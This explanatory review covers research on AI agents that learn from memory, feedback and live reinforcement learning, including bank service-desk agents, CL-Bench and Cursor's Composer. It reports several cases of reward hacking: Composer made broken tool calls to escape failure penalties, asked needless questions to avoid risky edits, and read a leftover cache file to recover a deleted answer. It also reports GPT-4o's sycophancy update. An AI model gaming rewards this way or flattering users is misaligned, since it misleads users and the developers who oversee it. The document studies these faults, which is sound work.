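As in ALFWorld, more abstract memories helped more. Even full records were slightly better than no memory on average, but they lowered the success rate on a set of command-line tasks from 31.5% to 27.0%. The overall gains were modest, with general insights adding 3.7 points when the agent had three attempts and 1.9 when it had one.

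Most of what carried over was good working habits. For example, an insight from competition problems led the agent to write its own quick test while repairing Django, a widely used web framework, and the agent solved a task it had failed without memory. Kim and colleagues attributed only 5.5% of the benefits they identified to specific algorithms.

They also examined tasks that the agent solved without memory but failed with it, and found three kinds of harm. In some cases, a memory entry looked relevant but came from a problem with a different structure, and the agent adopted its assumptions. In others, memories about testing gave the agent false confidence. It ran superficial checks of its own, was satisfied with the results and missed the formal requirements. In still others, the agent applied a practice that had worked before to a new task that called for something else, which often made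 the solution needlessly complicated.

One of the failures involved a C++ program that converts a person's age into years on other planets. The agent retrieved commands for creating a file in R, another programming language, and followed the same pattern to overwrite the C++ files without first looking at how the project was organised. Abstract advice also led to a failure, on a task that involved training a program to navigate mazes. The agent retrieved sensible advice to check that all the necessary files exist before starting a run that needs a lot of computing. It took this as a reason to do a short trial run instead of full training, and failed the task.

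Selecting memories more carefully didn't help here. On three of the benchmarks, the agent solved 58.4% of tasks without memory and 63.0% with insights chosen by a simple measure of similarity. It solved only 59.8% when a language model picked the best three of 20 candidates, and 60.8% when the model rewrote the insights to suit the task. Kim and colleagues suspect that nobody can tell at the start of a long task which knowledge it will require. That would also explain why repeated searches helped in ALFWorld.

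### Checking a lesson against its source

An agent that receives a lesson without the record behind it can't tell whether the lesson was ever true. In ALFWorld, one memory system stored the rule that a certain lamp task ends when an object is next to a lit lamp. A model had derived this rule from a record that contradicted it. The agent saw only the rule, followed it, and failed a task it could do without memory.

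Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, collected 355 failures across five memory systems, all on tasks that the agent had solved three times out of three without memory. A language model compared each failure with a successful run to find the cause, and attributed 52% of the failures to a memory entry that the agent had followed. The entry was wrong in 70 cases and valid but not applicable to the task in 41. The agent misused a valid entry in 45 cases and overlooked a better one in 28. The other 171 failures had no visible link to memory, and some were probably due to chance. When Lee and colleagues reran the agent without memory, it failed 9.7% of the tasks that it had solved in most earlier runs.

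Their own system, WikiTrace, links each lesson to a summary of the run it came from and to the full record, so the agent gets short, general advice but can still look up what happened. The agent starts with the lessons and is told to open the record when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another or comes from a failed run. With lessons alone, it failed 6.5% of the tasks it usually solved without memory, and with the links it failed 4.5%. Its average score was 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with lessons alone and 90.2 with the links.

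The benefit shrank when the agent had to use unfamiliar apps. In AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks on simulated apps, WikiTrace raised the score from 75.4 to 89.5 on ordinary test tasks, but only from 72.7 to 75.8 on tasks that required apps the agent hadn't practised with. Checking a lesson against its linked source can show that the lesson is wrong, but it can't teach the agent about an app that isn't in the records.

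### Separating memories by structure

Another approach is to limit which memories the agent receives for a new task. *LifeMem* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that groups records by the sequence of steps they follow, whatever their wording. A hotel booking and an online purchase could end up in the same group if both consist of searching, comparing options and confirming. A language model then writes a general skill for each group. On a new task, the agent receives the four most similar records from the same environment, along with the skills for those records' groups. The specific commands it sees therefore come only from an environment where they should work, while the general skills can come from any environment.

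Qiu and colleagues trained agents on a sequence of ten environments, including household tasks, online shopping and databases, and compared LifeMem with three other memory systems. With GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, the average score was 28.8 without memory, 41.9 with the best of the other systems and 44.1 with LifeMem. With two other models, LifeMem scored 1.6 and 3.2 points higher than the best of the other systems. Its advantage in retention was clearer. Later learning raised LifeMem's scores on earlier tasks by an average of 3% to 7%, depending on the model, while scores fell by 0.6% to 7% with a system that retrieved raw records without separating them.

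Most of this benefit seems to come from the simplest part of the design, supplying records from the same environment. With GPT-4o-mini, LifeMem scored 42.8 using only those records, and the skills added 1.3 points. The skills matter more when the agent has no records from its current environment. On an airline's customer service tasks, which were new to the agent, they raised the success rate from 32% to 38%, and adding records from other environments brought no further gain. But there were only 50 of these tasks, so the agent completed three more with the skills than without them.

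The main results also depend on similar environments following one another. When Qiu and colleagues shuffled the tasks, LifeMem's average fell by 4.5 points with GPT-4o-mini, and its lead over the best competing method shrank to 0.3 points. With a DeepSeek model, the average fell by 3.7 points, but LifeMem still led by 2.5. A deployed agent is likely to receive tasks in mixed order, such as a refund request after a repair booking. Holding back new records until there were five of the same kind, then filing them together, recovered 45% of the drop with GPT-4o-mini and 65% with DeepSeek.

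## Learning from feedback at work: a bank service desk and an exam of 600 assignments

An agent gets feedback in the course of its work when a customer accepts its solution or complains, and sometimes when a colleague later records what it should have done. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested whether agents with frozen models can learn from this feedback by storing lessons in external memory.

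Their agents served simulated bank customers in 97 tasks, each a conversation with a second language model playing a customer with a hidden goal. The agent has to find the bank's rules by keyword search in about 700 policy documents. It then uses tools to read and change the bank's database, and it succeeds if the database ends in exactly the right state. In earlier tests, leading models solved about 25% of these tasks, and only about 40% when the relevant documents were already in their instructions, so finding the policy is only part of the difficulty.

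The agents attempted all 97 tasks in each of four rounds, so that lessons from one round could help in the next. Tablan and colleagues compared three versions. The first kept no memory. The second learned after each conversation only whether it had succeeded. The third also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure, much as an employee might see how a supervisor resolved a ticket. They ran all three with Mistral Large, an open-weight model that a bank could host itself. With Claude Sonnet 5, they left out the second version to save money.

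### From a conversation to a rule

After each conversation, the agent reviews the conversation and the feedback, then writes one main rule in the form "WHEN this situation, THEN this action". An invented example is "WHEN a customer asks to cancel a card because of its annual fee but accepts a free card instead, THEN switch the account to the free card". The WHEN part has to name something the customer said or did, so the agent can later tell the case from similar ones. The THEN part copies tool names, products and amounts word for word, and after a correction the harness rejects a rule that leaves out any crucial detail. If two similar situations call for different actions, the agent can merge their rules into one with a branch for each. An agent that failed and received no correction doesn't know the right action, so its main rule can only be a warning about what to avoid.

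The harness discards any lesson the agent tries to save during a conversation, because the agent doesn't yet know whether its approach will work. A confident mistake could mislead it in every later conversation.

| Model | Feedback stored | Average success (%) | Solved in round 1 (of 97) | Solved in round 4 (of 97) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | None | 6.4 | 6 | 7 |
| | Verdict only | 10.3 | 5 | 14 |
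| | Verdict and correction | 17.0 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 24.8 | 22 | 24 |
| | Verdict and correction | 39.7 | 26 | 48 |

Mistral's average success rate was 1.6 times the baseline with verdicts and 2.6 times with corrections. The averages include the first round, so they understate what the agents had learned by the end. But supplying the corrections would take a lot of work in practice. Mistral failed 248 times in the first three rounds and received the right answer each time, which raised its score from 9 tasks to 23.

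Of the 84 tasks that Mistral never solved without memory, it solved 22 at least once with corrections and 5 with verdicts alone. Some of these successes are probably due to luck, since another four attempts without memory might also have solved a few.

Agents did not always solve a task again after solving it once. After a success, Mistral succeeded again in the next round 88% of the time with verdicts and 65% with corrections, and Sonnet did so 83% of the time with corrections. Even without memory, the figures were 61% for Mistral and 70% for Sonnet, because a task solved once is likely to be one of the easier ones. Corrections therefore did little for Mistral's consistency, while Sonnet's improvement is probably real, though its size is uncertain. Mistral's higher figure with verdicts doesn't show that verdicts produce more durable lessons, because 11 of the 16 tasks it solved with them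 were ones it could sometimes solve without memory, whereas most of those it solved with corrections were harder.

There was little sign that memory harmed existing skills. Without memory, Sonnet had solved 40 tasks at least once. With corrections, it failed every attempt at six of them, but it had solved five of those six only once. The sixth looks more like negative transfer. Sonnet solved it in three of four attempts without memory, in none with its own memory, and in all four with Mistral's. A misleading rule could explain this pattern, but so could chance, since this task is the most extreme of 97.

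### Repeated customers and new ones

Forward transfer, where lessons from one task help with a different one, was close to zero. By the end of the first round, the memory held lessons from dozens of customers, yet agents with memory had solved about as many tasks as those without. Nearly all the gain came from meeting the same task again. Tablan and colleagues suggest that this is because each task depends on its own rule. Even when a task repeats, the customer's wording varies, so the agent still has to recognise the situation.

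The study therefore shows that an agent can adapt to an unfamiliar employer whose problems recur. It doesn't show that the agent can handle a new kind of problem or a change of policy, because the bank's rules stayed the same throughout. The agent's instructions forbid it to contradict or weaken a verified rule. This keeps the agent from undoing good lessons by mistake, but it would also keep outdated ones in place. If the washing machine company shortened its return period, its agent could only save a separate note about the conflict and leave the memory system or a person to resolve it.

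The feedback was also always correct, while real customers sometimes accept wrong answers and real corrections may arrive late or never. Each version ran only once. Tablan and colleagues work for The Memory Company, which makes Spark, the memory system they used. They released their data and harness but didn't compare Spark with a simpler memory, such as a plain file of rules. Their results support learning from feedback, but are little evidence of whether a company needs Spark to do it.

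### Using another model's memory

Tablan and colleagues then froze the two memories built from corrections and gave each to the other model. Sonnet's memory raised Mistral's average from 6.4% to 28.9%, and Mistral's memory raised Sonnet's from 24.8% to 31.4%. Mistral did better with Sonnet's memory than with its own, with which it solved 23.7% of the tasks even in its fourth round. Still, a useful lesson in memory was often not enough. While building its memory, Sonnet had solved 49 tasks that Mistral never solved alone. With that memory, Mistral succeeded in only 31% of its attempts at them.

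Earlier work found that a model can do worse when given lessons from another model's work. In *MemCollab*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen model with 7 billion weights lessons from the work of a 32-billion-weight model, and the smaller model's score fell from 52.2% to 50.6% on a set of mathematics problems and from 42.7% to 34.1% on a set of programming problems. Lessons from its own work raised its mathematics score to 60.0% and left its programming score unchanged. Chang and colleagues argue that the borrowed lessons mixed useful knowledge with the larger model's habits.

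They reduced the problem by comparing a successful attempt at a task with other models' attempts and storing only what made the difference. With these lessons, the small model scored 67.0% in mathematics and 74.4% in programming. Most of the programming gain didn't require a second model, since the small model reached 73.3% by comparing several of its own attempts.

The two studies stored different kinds of memories. The bank's rules record what one employer requires, which is the same for every model. Chang and colleagues stored ways of solving problems, which may suit one model better than another. They also tested the lessons on new problems, whereas the bank agents were tested on the tasks that the rules came from. Tablan and colleagues argue that their memories are more than stored answers because they transfer between models. This is weak evidence, since a stored answer would help another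 model too.

### Five linked assignments

In many jobs, one assignment builds on the last. *Continual Learning Exam*, published in October 2026, tests this with 120 "ladders" of five assignments each, written by more than 50 professionals and covering 89 roles. The agent must pass each level to reach the next. One ladder concerns a team whose chip contains an old version of Ibex, an open-source processor core:

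1. The team's lead asks what an upgrade would involve. The agent compares the old and new versions, lists every changed connection, and identifies the bug fixes that affect the chip.
2. A colleague asks whether the chip's counter of completed instructions can be trusted. The agent starts from its list of fixes, runs a test program on a simulation of the chip, and explains each wrong reading.
3. The team decides to keep the old core and patch it. One fix needs a signal that the old core lacks, as the agent found at level 1, so it has to adapt that fix and then repeat the tests from level 2.
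4. A security architect must approve the patched core. The agent rechecks its original list for a new version of the hardware, tests which security fixes matter, and keeps the earlier patches working.
5. Customers need a notice of faults in two chips already on sale, one of which has an even older core. The agent repeats its earlier tests on that core and corrects a draft notice wherever the measurements disagree with it.

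Levels have 27 requirements on average, and a submission passes only if it meets all of them. The AI grader that checks submissions agreed with people on 96.9% of individual requirements, but there is no figure for whole levels, where one wrong judgement can change the result.

Seventeen systems took the exam, combining 11 models with four harnesses. The models' weights stayed frozen, but each system could keep notes and skills from one ladder to the next. In the first run, an agent had one chance to pass each level. In the second, an agent that failed was told which category of requirements it had missed and could revise its work once. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code harness, passed 42.2% of levels in the first run. In the second, it passed 47.7% of levels and completed 23.3% of the ladders. The median improvement between the two runs was 5.3 points.

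The 47.7% score counts levels that Opus 5 never reached as failures, because one failure ends the ladder. In the second run, Opus 5 reached 378 of the 600 levels and passed 286 of them, or 76%. That 76% isn't a fair estimate for all 600 levels, since the agent reached later levels only on ladders where it was already doing well.

### Separating learning from ability

The exam's results can't show how much of this performance came from learning. Measuring that would require rerunning the same system with its memory reset before each ladder, a comparison the paper describes but doesn't report. The 5.3-point gain comes from both feedback and a second chance at the same assignment, and some agents might have improved on a second try without feedback.

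Success at later levels doesn't prove that an agent remembers earlier ones either. Files from those levels stay in its workspace, so an agent that remembered nothing could still open its own list of bug fixes. The choice of harness affected the results. With the same six models and one revision allowed, agents passed an average of 28.2% of levels with Hermes-Agent and 16.8% with OpenClaw. But the harnesses differ in their tools and instructions as well as memory, so memory may account for only part of the gap.

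*SCLATE* (2026) compares each memory set-up with the same harness without memory, which the exam does not do, though its tasks differ from the exam's. Over 30 simulated workdays, every memory set-up did better than the harness alone for all ten models tested, but no memory system was the best for every model.

CL-Bench, the benchmark by Asawa and colleagues, builds this comparison into its score. Its agents work through sequences of related tasks in six fields, including software repair, sales forecasting and poker. Each system also attempts every task with its memory reset. Its gain is the share of the possible improvement that it achieves:

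gain = (reward with memory − reward without memory) ÷ (highest possible reward − reward without memory)

If an agent earns 0.2 without memory and 0.4 with it, and the maximum is 1, its gain is 25%. A strong model that learns nothing has a gain of zero.

The table shows results for four kinds of memory, all tested with GPT-5.4. Mem0 extracts facts and retrieves the most relevant ones, the notepad is a page of notes that the agent rewrites, and ACE is the playbook method from the Berkeley comparison. The last gain column comes from the public leaderboard, where scores have changed since June.

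| Memory | Gain in the June paper (%) | Gain on the leaderboard (%) | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 20.1 | 18.9 | $18 |
| Mem0 | 20.2 | 22.4 | $18 |
| Notepad | 7.8 | 15.6 | $14 |
| ACE | 8.6 | 7.7 | $63 |

Full history beat the notepad and ACE but not Mem0. On total reward, however, it led Mem0 by 20.1% to 15.1% in the paper, though the margins of error overlap. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history had the best overall result in June, a gain of 25.4%.

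Memory sometimes hurt performance. Sonnet 4.6 won about 317 betting units over 120 hands of poker without memory and 115 when it kept notes. The opponent changed its style of play several times, so notes about one style could mislead the agent against the next. In the sales task, an agent decided from one round of feedback that it had overestimated demand for a bed frame, and forecast flat sales for five years. After the next round, it decided it had underestimated demand and forecast growth of about 16% a year. Both times, the agent gave the latest result more weight than everything it had learned about the long-term trend.

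In one CL-Bench task, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database. Halfway through, a migration renames a table and changes how some data are stored. With GPT-5.4, the agent with Mem0 scored 17.2 points out of 40, and the agent with full history scored 13.9. The totals cover both halves, so they don't show which agent recovered better from the migration.

### Mixed work and newer models

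The CL-Bench agents work in one field at a time, but a company's agent may have to switch between several in a day. In *Routed Continual Learning*, Philip, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026) mixed all of CL-Bench's tasks with the 97 banking tasks and tested newer models than those in the June paper. The table gives average rewards, which can be negative and have a maximum of 100.

| Model | No memory | One shared history | Separate histories | Separate memories of several kinds |
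|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | −5.5 | −3.0 | 21.1 | 21.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6.0 | 9.2 | 20.9 | 24.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.0 | 16.8 | 38.7 | 46.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.8 | 16.9 | 34.0 | 40.1 |

A single shared history raised rewards by at most 4 points, and not at all for Opus 5. When a language model sorted tasks into groups, each with its own history, rewards rose by 12 to 24 points. The sorting model saw the task and short descriptions of the existing groups, but no field labels. As with LifeMem, most of the benefit seems to come from supplying experience of the same kind of work.

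In the last column, the sorting model could also choose a different kind of memory for each group, such as a statistical model for repeated measurements. This added as many as 8 more points and cut costs by 65% to 72% compared with the shared history. The extra gain may not carry over fully to other work, because Philip and colleagues selected the kinds of memory while developing the system on CL-Bench.

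*Measure Learning at Steady State* (2026) argues that CL-Bench's sequences are too short to identify the best form of memory, because an agent that keeps its full history has to read and pay for more text with each new task. The paper didn't test Mem0 or ACE on longer sequences, so it doesn't show that they would do better.

Newer models don't always score higher. On the exam's ladders, with one revision allowed, Gemini 3.6 Flash passed 23.5% of levels, version 3.7 passed 33.7% and version 3.8 passed 30.7%. Asawa and colleagues' CL-Bench leaderboard still lists only the 12 original systems, although the same website ranks Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on other tests.

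### When to trust a lesson

Sorting experience by field doesn't remove lessons that are wrong. Huang and Ma (2026), in *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents*, measured how many stored lessons do harm. They took the memories that four systems had built on three of CL-Bench's tasks, removed one entry at a time, and compared the agent's later scores with and without it. They counted an entry as harmful only if the whole 95% confidence interval for its effect was below zero. They counted 12% to 13% of Mem0's entries as harmful, 19% to 23% of ACE's, and 26% to 33% of those from two systems that write reusable skills. If no entry had any effect, about 2.5% would be counted as harmful by chance.

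Their remedy treats observations and generalisations differently. If an agent inspects a database and sees which column stores order amounts, it can use that fact immediately. If it infers from a single task that pending orders never count as revenue, it can use that claim only after later tasks support it, and may discard it if it finds contrary evidence. Adding this check to the two skill-writing systems raised their database scores from 0.147 to 0.192 and from 0.158 to 0.224, with smaller gains on software repair. Huang and Ma's complete system had the highest overall score with each of the four models they tested.

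By this standard, the WHEN part of each bank rule would have to wait. A correction proves that the THEN part was right for one customer, but the WHEN part is the agent's guess about which other customers the rule applies to. Waiting would reduce the bank agents' gains, though, because most of them came from using a rule the next time the same situation came up.

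## Cursor's Composer: a coding model retrained on its users' reactions

The bank agents stored what they learned as notes, and their models' weights stayed frozen. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, has retrained the weights of its model Composer while customers were using it. Composer reads and edits a customer's code and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues), which Daily Dose of Data Science dates to March 2026, explains how Cursor turns customers' reactions into rewards for reinforcement learning. Cursor had already used the method on Tab, its tool for completing code as a programmer types.

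### What a simulator can't copy

Developers usually train coding agents on simulated jobs by copying a code repository onto an isolated computer, giving the model a task there and rewarding it for a good result. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes this kind of training inside the same harness that customers use. The simulated computer behaves almost like a real one, which helps explain why reinforcement learning works so well for coding. But in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor says that a model can sometimes tell when it is running in a fake environment.

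People are much harder to simulate. In CursorBench, a set of tests Cursor built from its own engineers' sessions, the median request is 390 characters and the median solution changes 181 lines of code. In the public benchmarks Cursor used for comparison, the medians range from 1,185 to 3,055 characters and from 7 to 10 lines. Real users leave a lot unsaid, then correct the agent as it works. A second language model can play the user, as in the bank experiment, but the agent then learns to satisfy an imperfect imitation.

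Live training removes this form of domain shift because the people who supply the training data are the people the agent works for. They aren't a random sample, though, because someone who gives up on the agent after a bad week supplies no more data. The model therefore learns mostly from customers it already satisfies. Fireworks, which provided infrastructure for Composer's training, makes the related point in posts collected by PulseAugur that the method works only if the model is already good enough that people want to use it.

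### From a reaction to new weights

One cycle goes as follows:

1. Cursor serves the current version of Composer to customers who use Auto, a setting in which Cursor picks the model.
2. Software in the editor records how they respond to the model's work. A cycle collects billions of tokens.
3. Cursor converts these reactions into rewards.
4. Training adjusts all of the model's weights.
5. The new version takes a set of regression tests, including CursorBench, which check that it hasn't become significantly worse.
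6. If it passes, Cursor releases it and the next cycle begins.

The whole process takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. This speed keeps the training data on-policy or close to it, which also tends to reduce forgetting. Jackson and colleagues expect older data to carry a greater risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even fresh data give a noisy signal, and training needs large batches to make progress. Some of the noise probably arises because a live user normally sees only one attempt at a request, whereas GRPO can compare eight attempts at the same task. A single bad reaction may only mean that the task was hard.

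Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 by giving different versions to different groups of users.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits that persist in the customer's code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

All three changes are improvements, but Jackson and colleagues don't give the starting rates, the number of users or the margins of error. The figures also don't measure forgetting.

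The first measure, the share of edits that persist, can also rise when the agent becomes less useful. Suppose customers make 100 requests, 60 easy and 40 hard, and that 95% of easy edits persist but only 50% of hard ones. If the agent attempts all the requests, 77 of its 100 edits persist, or 77%. If it avoids half of the hard ones, 67 of its 80 edits persist, or 84%. The rate rises by 7 points, but customers get ten fewer lasting edits. Composer did at one point learn to avoid risky edits, though Cursor's results may not contain this effect.

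### Two ways to escape a penalty

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to raise its reward without doing what the developer wanted, which is called reward hacking. In the first case at Cursor, the company originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer then began to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing.

This can happen without the model planning it. Valid attempts at hard tasks often fail, and training on each failure makes similar attempts less likely. Broken calls were left out of the training data, so training did not make them less likely, and their share of the model's behaviour could grow. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls and counting them as bad examples.

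Composer's second fault, which looked more like good conduct, was that it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Jackson and colleagues want the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but they say a quirk in the reward meant the incentive to put off edits never reversed. Without a correction, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply.

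Some invented rewards show how this can happen. Let an accepted edit earn one point, a rejected edit cost one point and a question earn nothing. If p is the chance that the user will reject the edit, then

expected reward for editing = (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

This is negative whenever *p* is above 50%, so asking scores higher than any edit that is more likely to fail than succeed. With these numbers, editing still scores higher than asking on easier edits, so Composer's actual reward probably weighted failures more heavily relative to successes. If an accepted edit earns only *a* points, asking scores higher whenever *p* is greater than *a*/(1 + *a*). That threshold is 20% when *a* is 0.25, and when *a* is zero, asking scores higher than any edit that could fail.

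### What a question should earn

Under the 50% threshold, an agent consults someone when it will probably fail, but a question helps only if the answer improves the work. If a user asks the agent to delete "the old login page" from a project that has two of them, asking which one they mean would help. A question may not help with a difficult bug that the user has already described perfectly, even if the agent is likely to fail.

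| | Ambiguous deletion | Clear but difficult bug |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rejection if the agent edits now | 40% | 60% |
| Chance of rejection after the user answers a question | 5% | 60% |
| Expected reward for editing now | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Reward for asking, faulty version | 0 | 0 |
| Expected reward for asking, corrected version | +0.7 | −0.4 |

Under the faulty version, the agent guesses which page to delete and asks a pointless question about the bug. The corrected version gives the question the later edit's reward, minus 0.2 points for interrupting the user, so the agent asks about the page and starts work on the bug. This is the penalty rule for help requests, except that the person only supplies information and the agent still does the work. The relevant comparison is therefore between the agent's chances of failure before and after the answer.

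The reward also has to penalise unfinished work. Otherwise, the agent could abandon the bug and get a reward of zero, which is better than the expected reward of −0.2 for trying. More harmful failures should also get larger penalties, because deleting the wrong page can do more harm than a failed repair that the user immediately rejects.

The benefit of asking the user a question is hard to measure from live data, because Cursor can see how the later edit turns out but not what would have happened without the question. A developer could estimate the difference by having the agent ask in a random half of similar cases and edit immediately in the rest. A simulator can run the same case both ways, but only with a simulated user.

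Cursor noticed the fault by monitoring how often Composer made edits, then changed the reward until that rate stabilised. Jackson and colleagues don't give the new formula. A stable rate is reassuring, but the agent could still be asking about the wrong requests. Cursor also tests how Composer 2 handles ambiguous requests, which is closer to what a developer needs to know. A flat penalty on questions would be a poor fix because many coding agents already ask too few.

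### An update that users liked

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but harder for a model to get away with, because real users want their work done and will object, whereas in a simulator a model that cheats gets a higher score. Their argument holds for faults that users notice and dislike. But the faulty reward did not penalize Composer's needless questions, and Cursor found them by watching a separate statistic. Some faults are even harder to catch because users enjoy them.

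In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then widely used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not say how much of the harm came from the ratings alone.

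Before release, the update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response. OpenAI finished the release on a Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

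In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. Composer has a similar weakness, because most of its feedback arrives within an hour of an edit. Code offers some protection, since users are less likely to approve of a program that crashes than of a flattering reply. But an edit with a hidden security flaw may satisfy the user for months, and the model will have received its reward long before anyone finds the flaw.

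After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when user tests looked good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also concluded that no launch is small, which is hard to reconcile with Cursor's pace of a release every five hours. In the two days it took OpenAI to recognise its mistake, Cursor could have released nine new versions, each trained on reactions to the one before. Cursor could also release a fix quickly, but only after someone had recognised the problem.

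### Safety tests on a model that keeps changing

If a developer tests a model and releases it unchanged, the safety results apply to the model people use. With live retraining, a version tested in the morning may be replaced by the evening, and the results may not apply to the new version. The developer also has less control over what the model learns. Developers can choose simulated tasks that encourage good conduct, but they can't choose the work customers bring, some of which may reward bad habits.

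Cursor's regression tests can catch a sudden decline but could miss a slow one. Suppose a model refuses 95% of requests to write malicious code, and each update lowers that rate by 0.1 percentage points. A test with 1,000 such requests has a margin of error of about 1.4 points, so it can't reliably detect the change from one version to the next. After 144 updates, which is a month at Cursor's fastest pace, the model would refuse only about 81%. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, leaving a typical drift of about one point. The danger comes from steady pressure in one direction, such as users' dislike of refusals. A developer can guard against this by comparing each new version with both its predecessor and a fixed version that passed full safety testing.

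Rejecting every update that makes a model worse at something would be too strict. People also lose skills they don't use, and it is acceptable for a coding model to get somewhat worse at poetry. The developer has to decide which abilities the model must keep. For a coding agent, these should include refusing to write malware and asking before it deletes data, even though neither does much to increase the number of edits that persist.

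Full safety testing every five hours may cost too much. A developer could instead run it on a schedule, or whenever the model's answers to a fixed set of safety questions differ too much from those of the last fully tested version. The developer could also restrict live learning to text, as with the bank agents, so that a person can read each new rule before it takes effect. But if updating the weights produces better agents, competition will discourage developers from restricting learning to text.

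The tests can also become unreliable. Cursor's March report said that building CursorBench from internal sessions completely avoided contamination by training data. In July, Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* disclosed that an earlier copy of Cursor's code had accidentally entered that model's training data, giving it an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench. Cursor removed the data for future models. A version that had become worse at unfamiliar work could pass a regression test with the same problem.

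Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer specialised for particular organisations or kinds of work. This could reduce negative transfer between customers who want different things, since one team may prefer a coding style that another considers a mistake. But it would multiply the amount of testing, because a safety result for one version wouldn't automatically apply to the others.

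### Cursor's later models

Cursor has said little about live retraining since March. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May, describes more simulated training, with 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, and a more precise way to correct behaviour. For example, if the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, Cursor inserts a hint at that point listing the available tools, then uses a form of self-distillation to train the model to respond without the hint as it does with it. This could in principle discourage needless questions without penalising useful ones, provided that someone can tell them apart.

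The simulated training also led to reward hacking. In one task, Composer 2.5 had to rebuild a function that Cursor had deleted, and it recovered part of the answer from a leftover cache file. Cursor found such cases with AI monitoring tools.

Cursor and SpaceX's AI division trained Grok 4.5 on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including records of how users work with code and agents. Training on stored records is different from updating a model on reactions to its current version. Neither announcement mentions live retraining, so it is unclear whether Cursor still does it. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August (Cursor, 2026). *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the editor became Grok Build on 30 November but kept its agent harness.

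The method may have to change anyway as tasks get longer. Cursor trained the later Grok 4.7 on harder problems that take many hours. Jackson and colleagues expect such work to bring less frequent but clearer feedback, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. The feedback will also arrive later. If a user reviews a job 15 hours after the agent finishes it, a model updated every five hours will have changed three times, and the feedback will no longer be on-policy.

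## Coding agents that lack information and do not ask

Cursor's Composer learned to ask needless questions because its reward made asking safer than editing. In early 2026, most coding agents instead asked too few. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Scale AI gave agents tasks with some necessary facts missing, along with a tool for asking a person about them. When they had all the facts, four leading models solved 75% to 89% of the tasks within three tries. When agents had to ask for some of the facts, the best of ten models solved 29%.

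### Removing facts from a task

The researchers took their tasks from two existing benchmarks. SWE-Bench Pro consists of repairs and additions to large code repositories. In BIRD, the agent turns plain-English questions into SQL, a database query language. They chose tasks that the best models could solve about 90% of the time. Experts then removed or obscured three to five facts in each, producing 300 tasks with 1,131 gaps in total.

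About 42% of the gaps are missing facts, such as the wording of a warning a program must display. Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as a question about "countries in the Middle East", which different users would list differently. The other 22% are contradictions, such as a request for patients who are both middle-aged and geriatric.

Each gap had to have a single correct answer that the agent could neither look up nor guess. Elfeki and colleagues rejected gaps with a conventional answer, such as retrying three times, because an experienced developer would guess it. They also wiped each repository's history, where an agent might have found the original text. They then checked that models passed each task at most 5% of the time without the asking tool, and that at least one model passed about 90% of the time when given all the answers.

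A failure on the benchmark is therefore likely to come from a missing fact. But the same checks exclude ordinary tasks where a sensible guess is usually right, so the scores don't show how often agents fail in practice.

Most gaps in an agent's information become visible only after it starts work, so a company can't avoid the problem by having the agent ask everything at the start. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved more than 60% of the gaps when it had normal access, but 11% when it had to ask its questions without inspecting the database.

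### One task and its two scores

One of the benchmark's requests is to count "quick pit stops" in a database that doesn't define "quick". The other details in this example are invented. A user asks how many quick pit stops each motor racing team made in European races in 2011, excluding drivers who didn't finish.

1. The agent inspects the database and finds how long each stop took, but nothing that defines a quick one. It asks for the limit, and the answer is 23.5 seconds.
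2. It sees a race in Turkey and asks whether this counts as European. The answer is yes.
3. It asks for general guidance on analysing pit stops. The tool replies only that the question is irrelevant, because it doesn't target a particular gap.
4. It asks how to sort the results and gets the same reply.
5. The database's documentation requires team totals to include every driver, which contradicts the request. The agent overlooks the conflict, leaves out the drivers who didn't finish, and submits a wrong answer.

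Elfeki and colleagues score the agent's questions in two ways:

recall = gaps resolved ÷ gaps in the task

precision = relevant questions ÷ questions asked

Here the agent resolved two of three gaps, so its recall is 67%. Two of its four questions were relevant, so its precision is 50%. A combined score, Ask-F1, is high only if both are high:

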